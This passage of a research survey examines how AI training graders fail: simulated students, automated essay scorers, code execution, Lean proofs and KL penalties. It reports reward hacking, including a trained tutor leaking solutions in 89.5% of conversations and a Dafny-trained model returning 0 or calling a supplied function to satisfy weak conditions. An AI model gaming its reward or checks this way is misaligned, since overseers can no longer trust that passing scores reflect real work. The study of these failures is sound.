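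Asking the models to answer as weak students typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics, and GPT-4.1 rose from 89.5% to 90.6% on the medical questions. The instructions named a level of ability but described it only briefly, and they included no examples of real students' mistakes. The experiment therefore rules out the simplest kind of simulation but does not show whether a detailed specification would work.

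Averaging a model's difficulty estimates over several student roles helped, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise cancelling out, because any single role could make the estimates better or worse. The models' difficulty ratings were also a weak guide to their own errors. When a model got one question wrong and another right, it had rated the first as harder only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

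In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) had GPT-4o sort 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode into Easy, Medium and Hard. It matched the site's label for 37.75% of them. Of the 385 problems LeetCode labeled Hard, GPT-4o called 321 Easy, 43 Medium and 21 Hard. Tabib and Deedar then had GPT-4o write 385 new problems that were meant to be Hard, and it rated 384 of them Medium and one Hard.

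A conventional statistical classifier got 86% of the original labels right, but it had a large advantage over GPT-4o. It had each problem's acceptance rate, which reflects how often real users fail, and numerical details, such as the size of the input, that the researchers had removed from GPT-4o's version of the problems. Nobody measured the difficulty of the new problems, so Medium may have been a fair rating for them.

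Still, GPT-4o rated the problems it had written as harder than most of those LeetCode labels Hard. A developer who used it to choose difficult exercises would favour the ones it had written. Self-play systems avoid this by counting how often a solver succeeds instead of asking a model to rate difficulty, but that measures what is hard for the solver, which may be quite different from what is hard for people.

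### Learning from real students' records

Prompted models also rarely reproduce a pupil's specific mistakes. Scarlatos and colleagues checked whether, at points in real tutoring conversations where the pupil had made an error, the simulated reply contained the same error. With simple instructions to act like a student, GPT-4.1 reproduced the error about 2% of the time. Adding a personality profile that a model had inferred from the full real conversation raised this to only 3%. GPT-5 mini was given the scoring criteria and reasoned about them before replying, yet it reproduced fewer than 1% of the errors.

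Training two small Llama models on 1,147 real conversations raised the figure to between 6.6% and 8.2%. Training had a larger effect on the type of reply, such as whether the pupil gives an answer or does something else, which matched the real pupil's 66–67% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4.1 with simple instructions. But the trained models were slightly worse at matching whether the pupil was right or wrong (56–57% compared with 59%). Training made the models converse more like pupils but taught them little about what each pupil knew.

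A further round of training used the average of seven automated measures as the reward. Most of the measures rose, but the simulated pupil made the same error as the real one less often. The rate fell from 8.2% to 5.8% for the smaller model and from 6.6% to 5.3% for the larger one. Averaging the measures allows gains in style to hide a loss in the quality that matters most for diagnosing a pupil. Scarlatos and colleagues also warn that a simulator trained on such measures can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring, and they recommend checks by human experts. Matching the exact error is a severe test, though, because the same pupil might make a different mistake on another day. Even a perfect simulation would therefore score well below 100%.

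StudentSim, developed by Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, goes further and builds a separate simulator for each person. Few students leave enough data to train a model from scratch, so StudentSim first trains one small model on records from 100 to 200 people in the same subject, then adapts a copy of it to each student. The evaluation covers 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students.

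Yang and colleagues measure the simulator's fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how well it reproduces what the student did on problems the simulator hasn't seen, such as the chess move the player chose or the option the pupil picked. Responsiveness is how often the simulator makes the intended correction after it is given a tutor's guidance about a mistake.

| | Chess | English writing | Mathematics |
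|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | 0.232 | 0.514 | 0.612 |
| Fidelity, StudentSim | 0.515 | 0.562 | 0.638 |
| Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.710 |
| Responsiveness, StudentSim | 0.907 | 0.642 | 0.918 |

StudentSim's clearest success in fidelity is in chess. In one position, three players each chose a different move, and each player's simulator predicted the right one. Much of the advantage over GPT-5.4 comes from having learned from human games at all, since Maia2, a chess model that predicts typical moves for a player's rating, reached 0.454. The gain over GPT-5.4 in mathematics is less than three percentage points. Chess also had far more data, with 1,000 training records per player in the second stage, against 153 per mathematics student and 73 per English learner.

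The responsiveness scores are harder to interpret because they compare the simulator with the intended correction rather than with what the real student did next. A simulator that accepted every piece of advice would score 1. Real students misunderstand or ignore advice, so a simulator with a high score may be easier to teach than the student it simulates. Yang and colleagues chose this measure because a student who never changes gives a tutor no feedback. They are right about that, but a student who changes too readily gives misleading feedback.

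### A tutor whose student already knew the answer

Suppose an AI tutor is learning to help the pupil who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 makes 2/5. The model playing the pupil can add fractions perfectly well, but its instructions tell it to begin with this mistake. The tutor's reward is the share of correct answers that the student gives after the conversation. The tutor tries two approaches, with these invented results:

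| What the tutor does | Simulated student correct afterwards | Real pupil correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Explains common denominators with a diagram | 80% | 50% |
| Says "Are you sure? Try again" | 90% | 5% |

The simulated student does slightly better after the empty prompt because the model already has the right answer, and a hint that it is wrong is enough to make it give that answer. A long discussion of the mistake keeps the model in its role as a student.

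The training program compares eight conversations, four in which the tutor explains and four in which it says "try again". The average reward is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so every explanation gets a value of −1 and every "try again" gets +1. Because the program divides by the standard deviation, this small difference in reward changes the tutor as much as a large one would, and in the wrong direction. The tutor learns to say "try again", and its reward rises while real pupils learn less.

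Measuring improvement instead of the final score wouldn't fix this. All eight conversations start from the same problem and the same student, so they share a starting score, which cancels out when the program subtracts the group's average. A before-and-after comparison would even look reassuring, because the student begins with a wrong answer and ends with a right one.

A control conversation exposes the problem. The developer replaces all of the tutor's messages with "try again" and measures how much the student improves. Here the student reaches 90% without any teaching, so the gain can't be attributed to the tutor. Asking the model the question without telling it to play a student would also show that it could already answer correctly.

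Neither check detects a tutor that gives away the answer to a student who really doesn't know it. To detect that, the developer needs to give the student a new problem of the same kind.

| Check | Reveals a student who already knew | Reveals a tutor who gave the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question beforehand, in the role of the pupil | No | No |
| Ask it beforehand, without the role | Yes | No |
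| Replace the tutor's messages with "try again" | Yes | No |
| Set a new problem of the same kind afterwards | No | Yes |

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, ran a real version of this kind of training, with the small model Llama-3.1-8B as the student. They kept only problems that this model had solved in between 1% and 60% of 64 attempts, which excludes anything it reliably knew. The tutor's reward was

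r = s + (a − 1) × λ,

where s is the share of correct answers after the conversation, a is 1 if a judge model approves of the tutoring every time it is asked and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The judge looks for tutors that give away the solution or are unhelpful in other ways. If it catches every leak, giving away the answer pays only when this raises the solve rate by more than λ.

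Trained with no penalty, the tutor raised the student's solve rate by 36.2 percentage points over its level before the conversation, compared with 11.3 points for the untrained tutor. It achieved this mostly by giving away the solution, which it did in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. A penalty of 0.75 cut the leaks to 10.6%, and the tutor still raised the solve rate by 25.3 points.

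A penalty of 1 or more should mean that a detected leak never increases a tutor's reward. Yet tutors trained with penalties of 1 and 1.25 leaked in 18.4% and 15.1% of conversations, according to a model not used in training. Either the training judge missed some leaks or the training hadn't yet eliminated the behavior.

Hints can raise the same doubt as leaks. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), a tutor based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model revealed the answer to an ordinary simulated student in only 4% of conversations, but the student solved 75% of the problems with its hints. The hints may have been excellent, or the student may have hardly needed them, and a control conversation would help to tell which. The same tutor revealed the answer in 70% of conversations with a student trained to extract it. Testing with a cooperative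 simulated student can therefore underestimate how often a tutor would give answers to a pupil who only wants to finish the homework.

Yang and colleagues tried to improve the reward by using a better simulated student. Their chess tutor sees a real player's recorded mistake and offers advice, StudentSim chooses a new move, and a chess engine measures how much better that move is. Eight competitive players then rated this tutor, a second trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and a third without reinforcement learning. The players found no misleading factual error in 90.5% of the first tutor's responses, 71.6% of the second's and 75.7% of the third's. Ratings for personalisation, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.93, 2.42 and 2.80, respectively.

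Yang and colleagues credit the trained simulator for the gains, but their reward for the first tutor also included two extra scorers, one that checked teaching style and one that penalised false descriptions of the board. The reward from GPT-5.4 depended only on the resulting move, so advice containing a false claim could score as high as accurate advice. The largest gains were in accuracy and personalisation, which the extra scorers targeted, while the rating for quality of guidance rose only from 3.08 to 3.31. Yang and colleagues point out that the scorers read the simulator's internal state, which wasn't possible with GPT-5.4. Even so, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the simulated player's reactions from the effect of the scorers. The raters also judged the advice without measuring whether it made anyone better at chess.

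### Nonsense essays and the flags against them

Automated essay scoring has had a related problem for much longer. Ellis Page, who developed the first such system in the 1960s, accepted that a computer couldn't judge whether a word was apt, so he had it count uncommon words instead. Modern systems use more measurements, but many work on the same principle. The e-rater system of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for graduate school applicants, measures features such as grammar errors, word length and the rarity of the vocabulary, and combines them in a formula fitted to human readers' scores.

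In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates built a program to exploit this. The work took four weeks of weekly meetings, according to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020). Their program, the BABEL generator, takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One of its essays includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

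The team submitted BABEL essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. All 38 essays that received a score got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score. Length made a large difference. Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, while all three essays with fewer than 500 words got a 4. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* also lists another essay that e-rater did not score normally and for which it gave a warning that 1,071 words were too many.

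Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), researchers at ETS, repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generating 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 topics. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version with new measures of coherence and grammar gave somewhat lower scores, but they were still far higher than the essays deserved. E-rater already had flags for problems such as repetition and straying off topic. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, had found that some of these flags were more consistent than others at identifying essays that e-rater and human readers would score differently.

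Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise BABEL essays using e-rater's own measurements. It separated nonsense from genuine work without error on 41,260 unseen essays. On 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged 90 according to the paper's breakdown by task, although the abstract gives 76, which is the count for one of the five tasks. Human readers had given 89 of the 90 the lowest mark or no valid mark. In important tests, flagged essays go to a person.

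Perelman objects that the flag solves the wrong problem. Candidates can't run BABEL in an exam room, but they can memorise rare words and pad their sentences, and he expects the flag to miss essays written this way. The details of the classifier give him some support. BABEL essays' scores for rare words hardly overlap with those of real essays, so the classifier can identify them without measuring whether the text makes sense. A real student's padded essay would look much more like other real essays.

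How much such padding would raise scores is less clear. Cahill and colleagues cite an earlier ETS study that replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with rarer synonyms and left 80–90% of the scores unchanged. Perelman replies that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. A human reader also scores every GRE essay, which limits the harm. The flag has worked against one generator, but we can infer little from that about other ways of gaming the same measurements.

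Switching to neural networks didn't by itself remove the weakness. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020), two neural essay scorers gave a BABEL essay 22 and 18 points out of 30.

Today's language models have the opposite problem, because their essays are too good to stand in for a pupil's. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for an Estonian school-leaving exam, and 19 received the maximum of 27 points. Human graders had given 764 real students an average of 13.95. A developer who tested an essay grader on GPT-4.1's essays would learn almost nothing about how it scores average work.

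### How far each remedy has got

Explicit knowledge states have the weakest direct evidence. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could behave consistently with a written profile of a student with attention difficulties. Every three turns of a conversation, the model filled in a questionnaire about itself, and three other models rated its behaviour. Its answers stayed stable, but in open conversation its behaviour drifted from the profile when the profile described moderate or strong difficulties. A developer who checked the simulation only by its questionnaire answers would have missed this drift.

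Fixed questions that kept returning to relevant school situations reduced the drift by up to 97%. Structured conversation is therefore an easy improvement, but Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues stress that a consistent simulation can still be inaccurate. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who made the simulation substantially more accurate by building each student's profile from earlier learning records. A specification seems to help more when it comes from data about a real student than when a developer writes "weak at fractions" and leaves the rest to the model.

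Training simulated students on real records has produced large gains in predicting chess moves and small gains in predicting answers in mathematics. In tutoring conversations, the simulated students improved but still failed to match more than 90% of real pupils' errors. The method also needs records of each student or of many similar students, which a developer won't have for a new course.

The researchers in this section found most of the failures by comparing simulated students with real pupils, although the comparison doesn't itself improve a simulation. Studies have often omitted this comparison. Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025), in *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, cite a review of work from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half of the studies of simulated learners had no formal validation.

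How simulated students should be compared with real ones depends on their use. To estimate difficulty, a simulated class needs to get the same questions wrong as real pupils do, but its members need not resemble particular children. To train a tutor, a simulated student has to respond to teaching as pupils would, and neither matching answers nor expert ratings can establish that it does. A developer could test this directly by ranking several versions of a tutor by how much simulated students improve, then checking whether the ranking holds when the same versions teach real pupils. Neither Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report such a test, so the evidence that gains in simulated students carry over to real ones is still indirect.

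## Answer keys, code execution, source documents and proof checkers

Real pupils' records can expose a faulty simulated student because they come from outside the model. Other graders can also use outside evidence, either information the generator lacks, such as the answer to the question, or the result of a mechanical check, such as executing a program. A grader with such evidence doesn't have to be as capable as the generator.

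A mechanical check also doesn't get worse as the generator's errors become subtler. If a program should return 12 and returns 13, the check rejects it, however convincing the reasoning behind it. The true positive rate (TPR), the true negative rate (TNR) and J can therefore stay the same as the generator improves. This holds only if the check tests the right thing, and most failures of this remedy come from checks that test the wrong thing.

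### Running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a self-play system in which the programming language Python supplies the answer key. One model plays both challenger and solver. As challenger, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output, so the challenger never needs to know the answer to its own question. The system turns these into three types of task:

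- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it.
- **Induction:** the solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that must also work on hidden examples.

Before accepting a deduction or abduction task, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice. To grade an abduction answer, it runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that produces the given output, so nobody has to list the valid answers. If the program squares a number and the output is 9, both 3 and −3 pass, even if the challenger used only 3.

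Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model this way raised its mathematics average from 23.9 to 39.1 and its coding average from 56.6 to 61.6. It scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems.

These checks can miss flawed tasks. Two matching runs don't prove that a program is deterministic, since one that returns a coin toss would pass half the time. Zhao and colleagues also place no constraint on the description in an induction task. If the challenger describes its program wrongly, a solver that follows the description can fail the hidden tests. Running the code also can't show whether a task teaches the solver anything, a weakness that Self-play SWE-RL describes in its own system.

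### Questions from a hidden document

No program can compute the answers to most questions about medicine or history, but a document may contain them. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two self-play systems in which a challenger reads a document and writes a question and answer from it, and a solver sees only the question. SPICE takes its documents from a fixed, curated collection. WIST, the newer system, searches the web, using a growing tree of topics to decide where to look.

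The same model can play both roles because the challenger's advantage comes from the document, not from greater ability. The table gives average scores on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. It includes R-Zero, which uses a majority vote as its answer key, for comparison.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
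| Qwen3-8B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

Both document-based systems beat R-Zero with every starting model, but never by more than 2.7 points. Better answer keys may explain only part of this improvement, because documents also bring in new topics and facts, while a vote among a model's own answers can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. When the researchers focused WIST on medicine, Qwen3-8B gained 14.8 points in that field.

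WIST's rule-based filter removes malformed questions, but such rules can't check whether the document is true, whether the challenger understood it, or whether the question makes sense without it. For example, "How many patients recovered?" has a clear answer in a report on one trial, but a reader without the report wouldn't know which patients the question means.

WIST's reward, like R-Zero's, is highest when half of the solver's attempts match the key. A key with a garbled answer that the solver never gives therefore earns less, but a key with a common wrong answer can still earn the maximum.

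### Optimisation problems

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPT-Zero, in which the challenger writes such a problem both as a story and as formulas. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solves the formulas, and the result becomes the answer key. The solver is given only the story. It writes its own formulas and code, and gets the full reward if both give results within 1% of Gurobi's.

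OPT-Zero started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and used no human-written problems. It averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for the standard Qwen3-8B. The best model trained on annotated data used about 50,000 examples and averaged 83.9%.

Gurobi is given only the formulas, so it can't detect a mismatch between them and the story. Suppose a bakery has eight hours of oven time. A cake takes two hours and earns £5, a loaf takes one hour and earns £3, and the bakery can sell at most four loaves. The best plan is four loaves and two cakes, for £22. If the challenger includes the sales limit in the story but leaves it out of the formulas, Gurobi solves the formulas correctly and returns eight loaves, for £24. A solver that follows the story and answers £22 is then marked wrong.

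OPT-Zero discards problems that none of the solver's attempts get right, which would remove some of these mismatches. But a solver that sometimes overlooks the sales limit will sometimes answer £24, so the bakery problem would stay in the training set and reward that mistake.

### Proof checkers and VP ≠ VNP

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how elegant the argument is. It rejects a proof that leaves out a case, even if the rest is coherent, whereas a language-model judge accepted GPT-4o's solution to the problem about primes despite that mistake.

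In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used Lean to check proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the determinant and the permanent, two similar quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. An n × n grid gives one product for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the conjecture was that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in n.

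An internal version of Anthropic's Claude proved this first. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The permanent needs at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. A polynomial such as n^k equals 2^(k log n), and for any fixed k the exponent c × (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes, its bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

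Few people could have refereed these VP≠VNP proofs unaided. In a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur describes the advance as far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of accompanying Lean code, and OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). Claude wrote Anthropic's proof, paper and Lean code. Lean checked every step before any mathematician had gone through the whole argument, so the speed and skill of human referees didn't limit what the generator could prove.

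### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the formal statement is the one people meant. For VP ≠ VNP, the definition of a computation has to allow intermediate results to be reused. If the definition forbade reuse by mistake, a proof could pass every check but establish a weaker theorem, because computations without reuse can need many more steps. To rule out such mistakes, someone who knows the field has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the tens of thousands of lines of proof.

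*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that this is the only job left for a judge in mathematics, and that proof-grading benchmarks such as QEDBENCH measure the wrong skill. The argument is persuasive where a formal proof exists, but many results still don't have one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and only about 45% came with any Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

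Writing a faithful statement can also be slow. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) cites a project in which expert mathematicians took a month to translate the statement of one key theorem into Lean. AI can translate statements faster, but people still have to check the translations. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice to that effect.

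Proof checkers can also be faulty. Xena mentions a recent bug in Lean of the type that could let it accept a proof of a false statement. The post recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and says nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's 722 papers.

Weak statements are more harmful in training, because the generator can learn to exploit them. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker proves that a program meets its written conditions for every possible input. Each program received a reward of 1 if it passed the checker and 0.1 if it only compiled. The average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

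Tan then examined the model's answers to five of these tasks and found that some of the conditions were far too weak. One task was meant to require a packing algorithm, but its only condition on the result was that it not be negative, so the model's program returned 0. Another task's conditions included a function that already computed the answer, and the model's program called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs because they met the conditions as written.

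Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of tasks and removed those with unfaithful, revealing or trivial conditions. In a new run on the remaining tasks, the reward peaked at only 0.247. Those tasks were also harder, which probably explains part of the difference. The filtering relied on a language-model judge, which had to assess the conditions instead of the programs.

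### Judges that overrule the answer key

Even with an answer key, developers often need a language model to recognise correct answers that are worded differently. This works only if the model follows the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and having 13 models grade answers against them. A model that followed the key would pass answers that matched the wrong reference and fail the originally correct ones.

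The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions, before and after the swap. An unrelated reference is the answer to another question in the set. A plausible reference is a believable wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote.

| Judge | Unrelated reference | Plausible reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
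| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% in this test. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the new reference, so GPT-4o may have rejected nearly everything when the reference was unrelated.

Accuracy seems to drop because the reference conflicts with the judge's own answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with a wrong answer that the judge itself had given, accuracy hardly changed. Changing the prompt helped only partly. With unrelated references, a firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's accuracy drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

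A judge's ability to overrule the answer key can be useful when the key is wrong, as some of the MT-Bench references were. But the key matters most on questions the judge would get wrong without it, and there a correct key conflicts with the judge's own answer.

Krumdick and colleagues found that correct references still help judges, including GPT-4o, on questions the judges themselves get wrong. Unrelated references are also an extreme test, since few real answer keys contain anything so absurd. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets in the swapping experiment, so this failure may mainly affect older and smaller judges. Developers who use such judges can swap a few references to check whether their judge follows a wrong key.

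### Checkers written by models

A system that invents its own tasks needs a new check for each one, and developers increasingly have models write those checks. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. It gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or repairing a piece of software, and had each model write a program to check solutions. It ran these checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, some valid and some not. The table shows results for five of the models.

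| Model that wrote the checkers | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 0.22 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 0.11 |

Every model's checkers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's checker contained a list of the tools a solution could use. The list omitted a permitted tool that only looks up a customer's past disputes, and the checker rejected all nine valid solutions. GPT-6 Astra had tested its checker on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the missing tool, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake.

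Most wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected everything. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers did this, accounting for more than 93% of the wrong rejections. Such checkers would do less harm in training than the average J suggests, because a generator learns nothing from a task on which all its attempts score the same. The 7.4% of deliberate cheats that GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted are more worrying, because training can reinforce any cheat that works.

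People write faulty checkers too. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because of defects in the original checkers or answer keys. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation of why models write checks that are too narrow. The study found that models are better at judging one candidate than at listing everything that should count as correct. In one experiment, a model saw 15 words and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score (which combines completeness and accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time and 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fitted.

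The difference was larger for code. Test suites written by four Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, while rejecting about 94% or more of incorrect ones. The faulty tests usually had a sensible input but the wrong expected output.

Missing answers are also hard to find afterwards. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models reviewing the keys noticed wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. To notice a missing entry, a reviewer has to think of it independently.

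The most successful method checked the test suites themselves, by running each one on a program known to be correct and discarding any suite that rejected it. For the Qwen2.5 models, this cut the share of correct programs rejected from between 58% and 81% to about 5% or less. But only 20% to 39% of the suites passed this check.

Repairing the suites saved many more of them. The researchers ran the correct program on the inputs that the model had chosen, and replaced any wrong expected outputs with the real ones. The share of Qwen2.5-14B's suites that were usable rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught about 95% of incorrect programs. As in Absolute Zero, the model chooses the input and execution supplies the output. However, this repair requires a correct program, which the developer may not have for a new task.

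Most of these experiments used older models that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost closed the gap between judging words and listing them, but reasoning didn't reliably fix the test suites. The results for GPT-6 Astra's checkers suggest the weakness persists in much newer models.

### Which tasks have outside evidence

Outside evidence works best when a program can compute or test the answer, or when people can state precisely what would count as correct, as in much of mathematics and programming. In these fields, the generator can go well beyond its human graders, as it did with VP ≠ VNP, as long as someone can understand the statement it has to prove. For factual questions, a document can provide the answer, but the grader is then only as reliable as the document and the model that read it.

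Lean could confirm that the proof of VP ≠ VNP was valid, but not that the theorem mattered. Fortnow drew on his knowledge of the field and its open questions when he called it the most important result of the year in computational complexity "for now". A research proposal has no finished result to check. Experts disagree about such proposals, and it may take years to learn whether one was a good idea.

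Advice is also hard to grade. A patient may recover despite bad advice or get worse despite good advice, so a single outcome is weak evidence of the advice's quality. Whether advice is good also depends on what the person wants, and no document or program can settle that for them.

Parts of this work allow mechanical checks. A program can rerun the calculations in a research paper, and a database search can confirm that the court cases in a legal opinion exist. These checks are useful, but a pointless paper can have correct calculations, and a bad legal strategy can cite real cases. If a developer rewards only the parts that a program can check, training does not select for quality in the rest.

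## Restricting what the generator may produce

When outputs can't be checked mechanically, a developer has to rely on the grader's judgement, which is more reliable if the generator avoids outputs the grader is likely to misjudge. Nobody can list those outputs in advance, so developers restrict the generator using something they can measure, such as its distance from the starting model or how much several graders disagree about its outputs.

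### A penalty for moving away from the start

A common restriction in reinforcement learning lowers the score of any output that training has made more likely:

adjusted score = r(a) − β log(π(a) / π₀(a)).

Here r(a) is the grader's score for output a, π(a) is the output's probability under the current policy, π₀(a) is its probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the starting policy,

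KL = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a)),

which is zero if nothing has changed.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the policy that maximises the average adjusted score:

π(a) = π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one output scores 0.1 more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e^(0.1/β). That factor is 2.7 for a β of 0.1 and about 22,000 for a β of 0.01.

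The earlier example of a learnable error shows what this does. Correct outputs scored 0.9 on average, ordinary mistakes scored 0.1, and wrong outputs with a certain feature always scored 1. If every output of a given kind gets its kind's average score, the formula gives these results:

| | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 76% | 96% | 29% | 0.3% |
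| Wrong in ordinary ways | 39% | 22% | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong, with the feature | 1% | 1.4% | 4% | 71% | 99.7% |
| Average score | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A strong penalty leaves many ordinary mistakes uncorrected, while a weak one lets the feature dominate the outputs. A β of 0.1 is the best setting in the table, although the score keeps rising as β falls below that.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured how much quality is lost by relying on this penalty alone. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against small reward models and, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model as the standard of true quality. To imitate disagreement among human annotators, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels. With a single reward model, a β of 0.2 stopped true quality from falling late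 in training, but the final policy was clearly worse than the best policy they obtained with other methods. These models are tiny by current standards and β depends on the scale of the scores, so the value of 0.2 won't carry over to other systems.

The deeper problem is that KL divergence ignores what the outputs contain. If a policy starts always doing something it used to do with probability p, and is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is log(1/p). Suppose a model answers in Chinese once in 10,000 times and overlooks a case in one proof out of five. Switching entirely to Chinese is harmless, but its divergence is 9.2, so it is penalized nearly six times as much as overlooking a case in every proof, which has a divergence of 1.6.

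Keeping the generator close to its starting model also helps only if the grader can judge the starting model's outputs. As a grader, Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of the wrong solutions from Qwen3-32B, even though Qwen3-32B had not been trained against it and so had zero KL divergence from its starting point.

### Lowering the score where graders disagree

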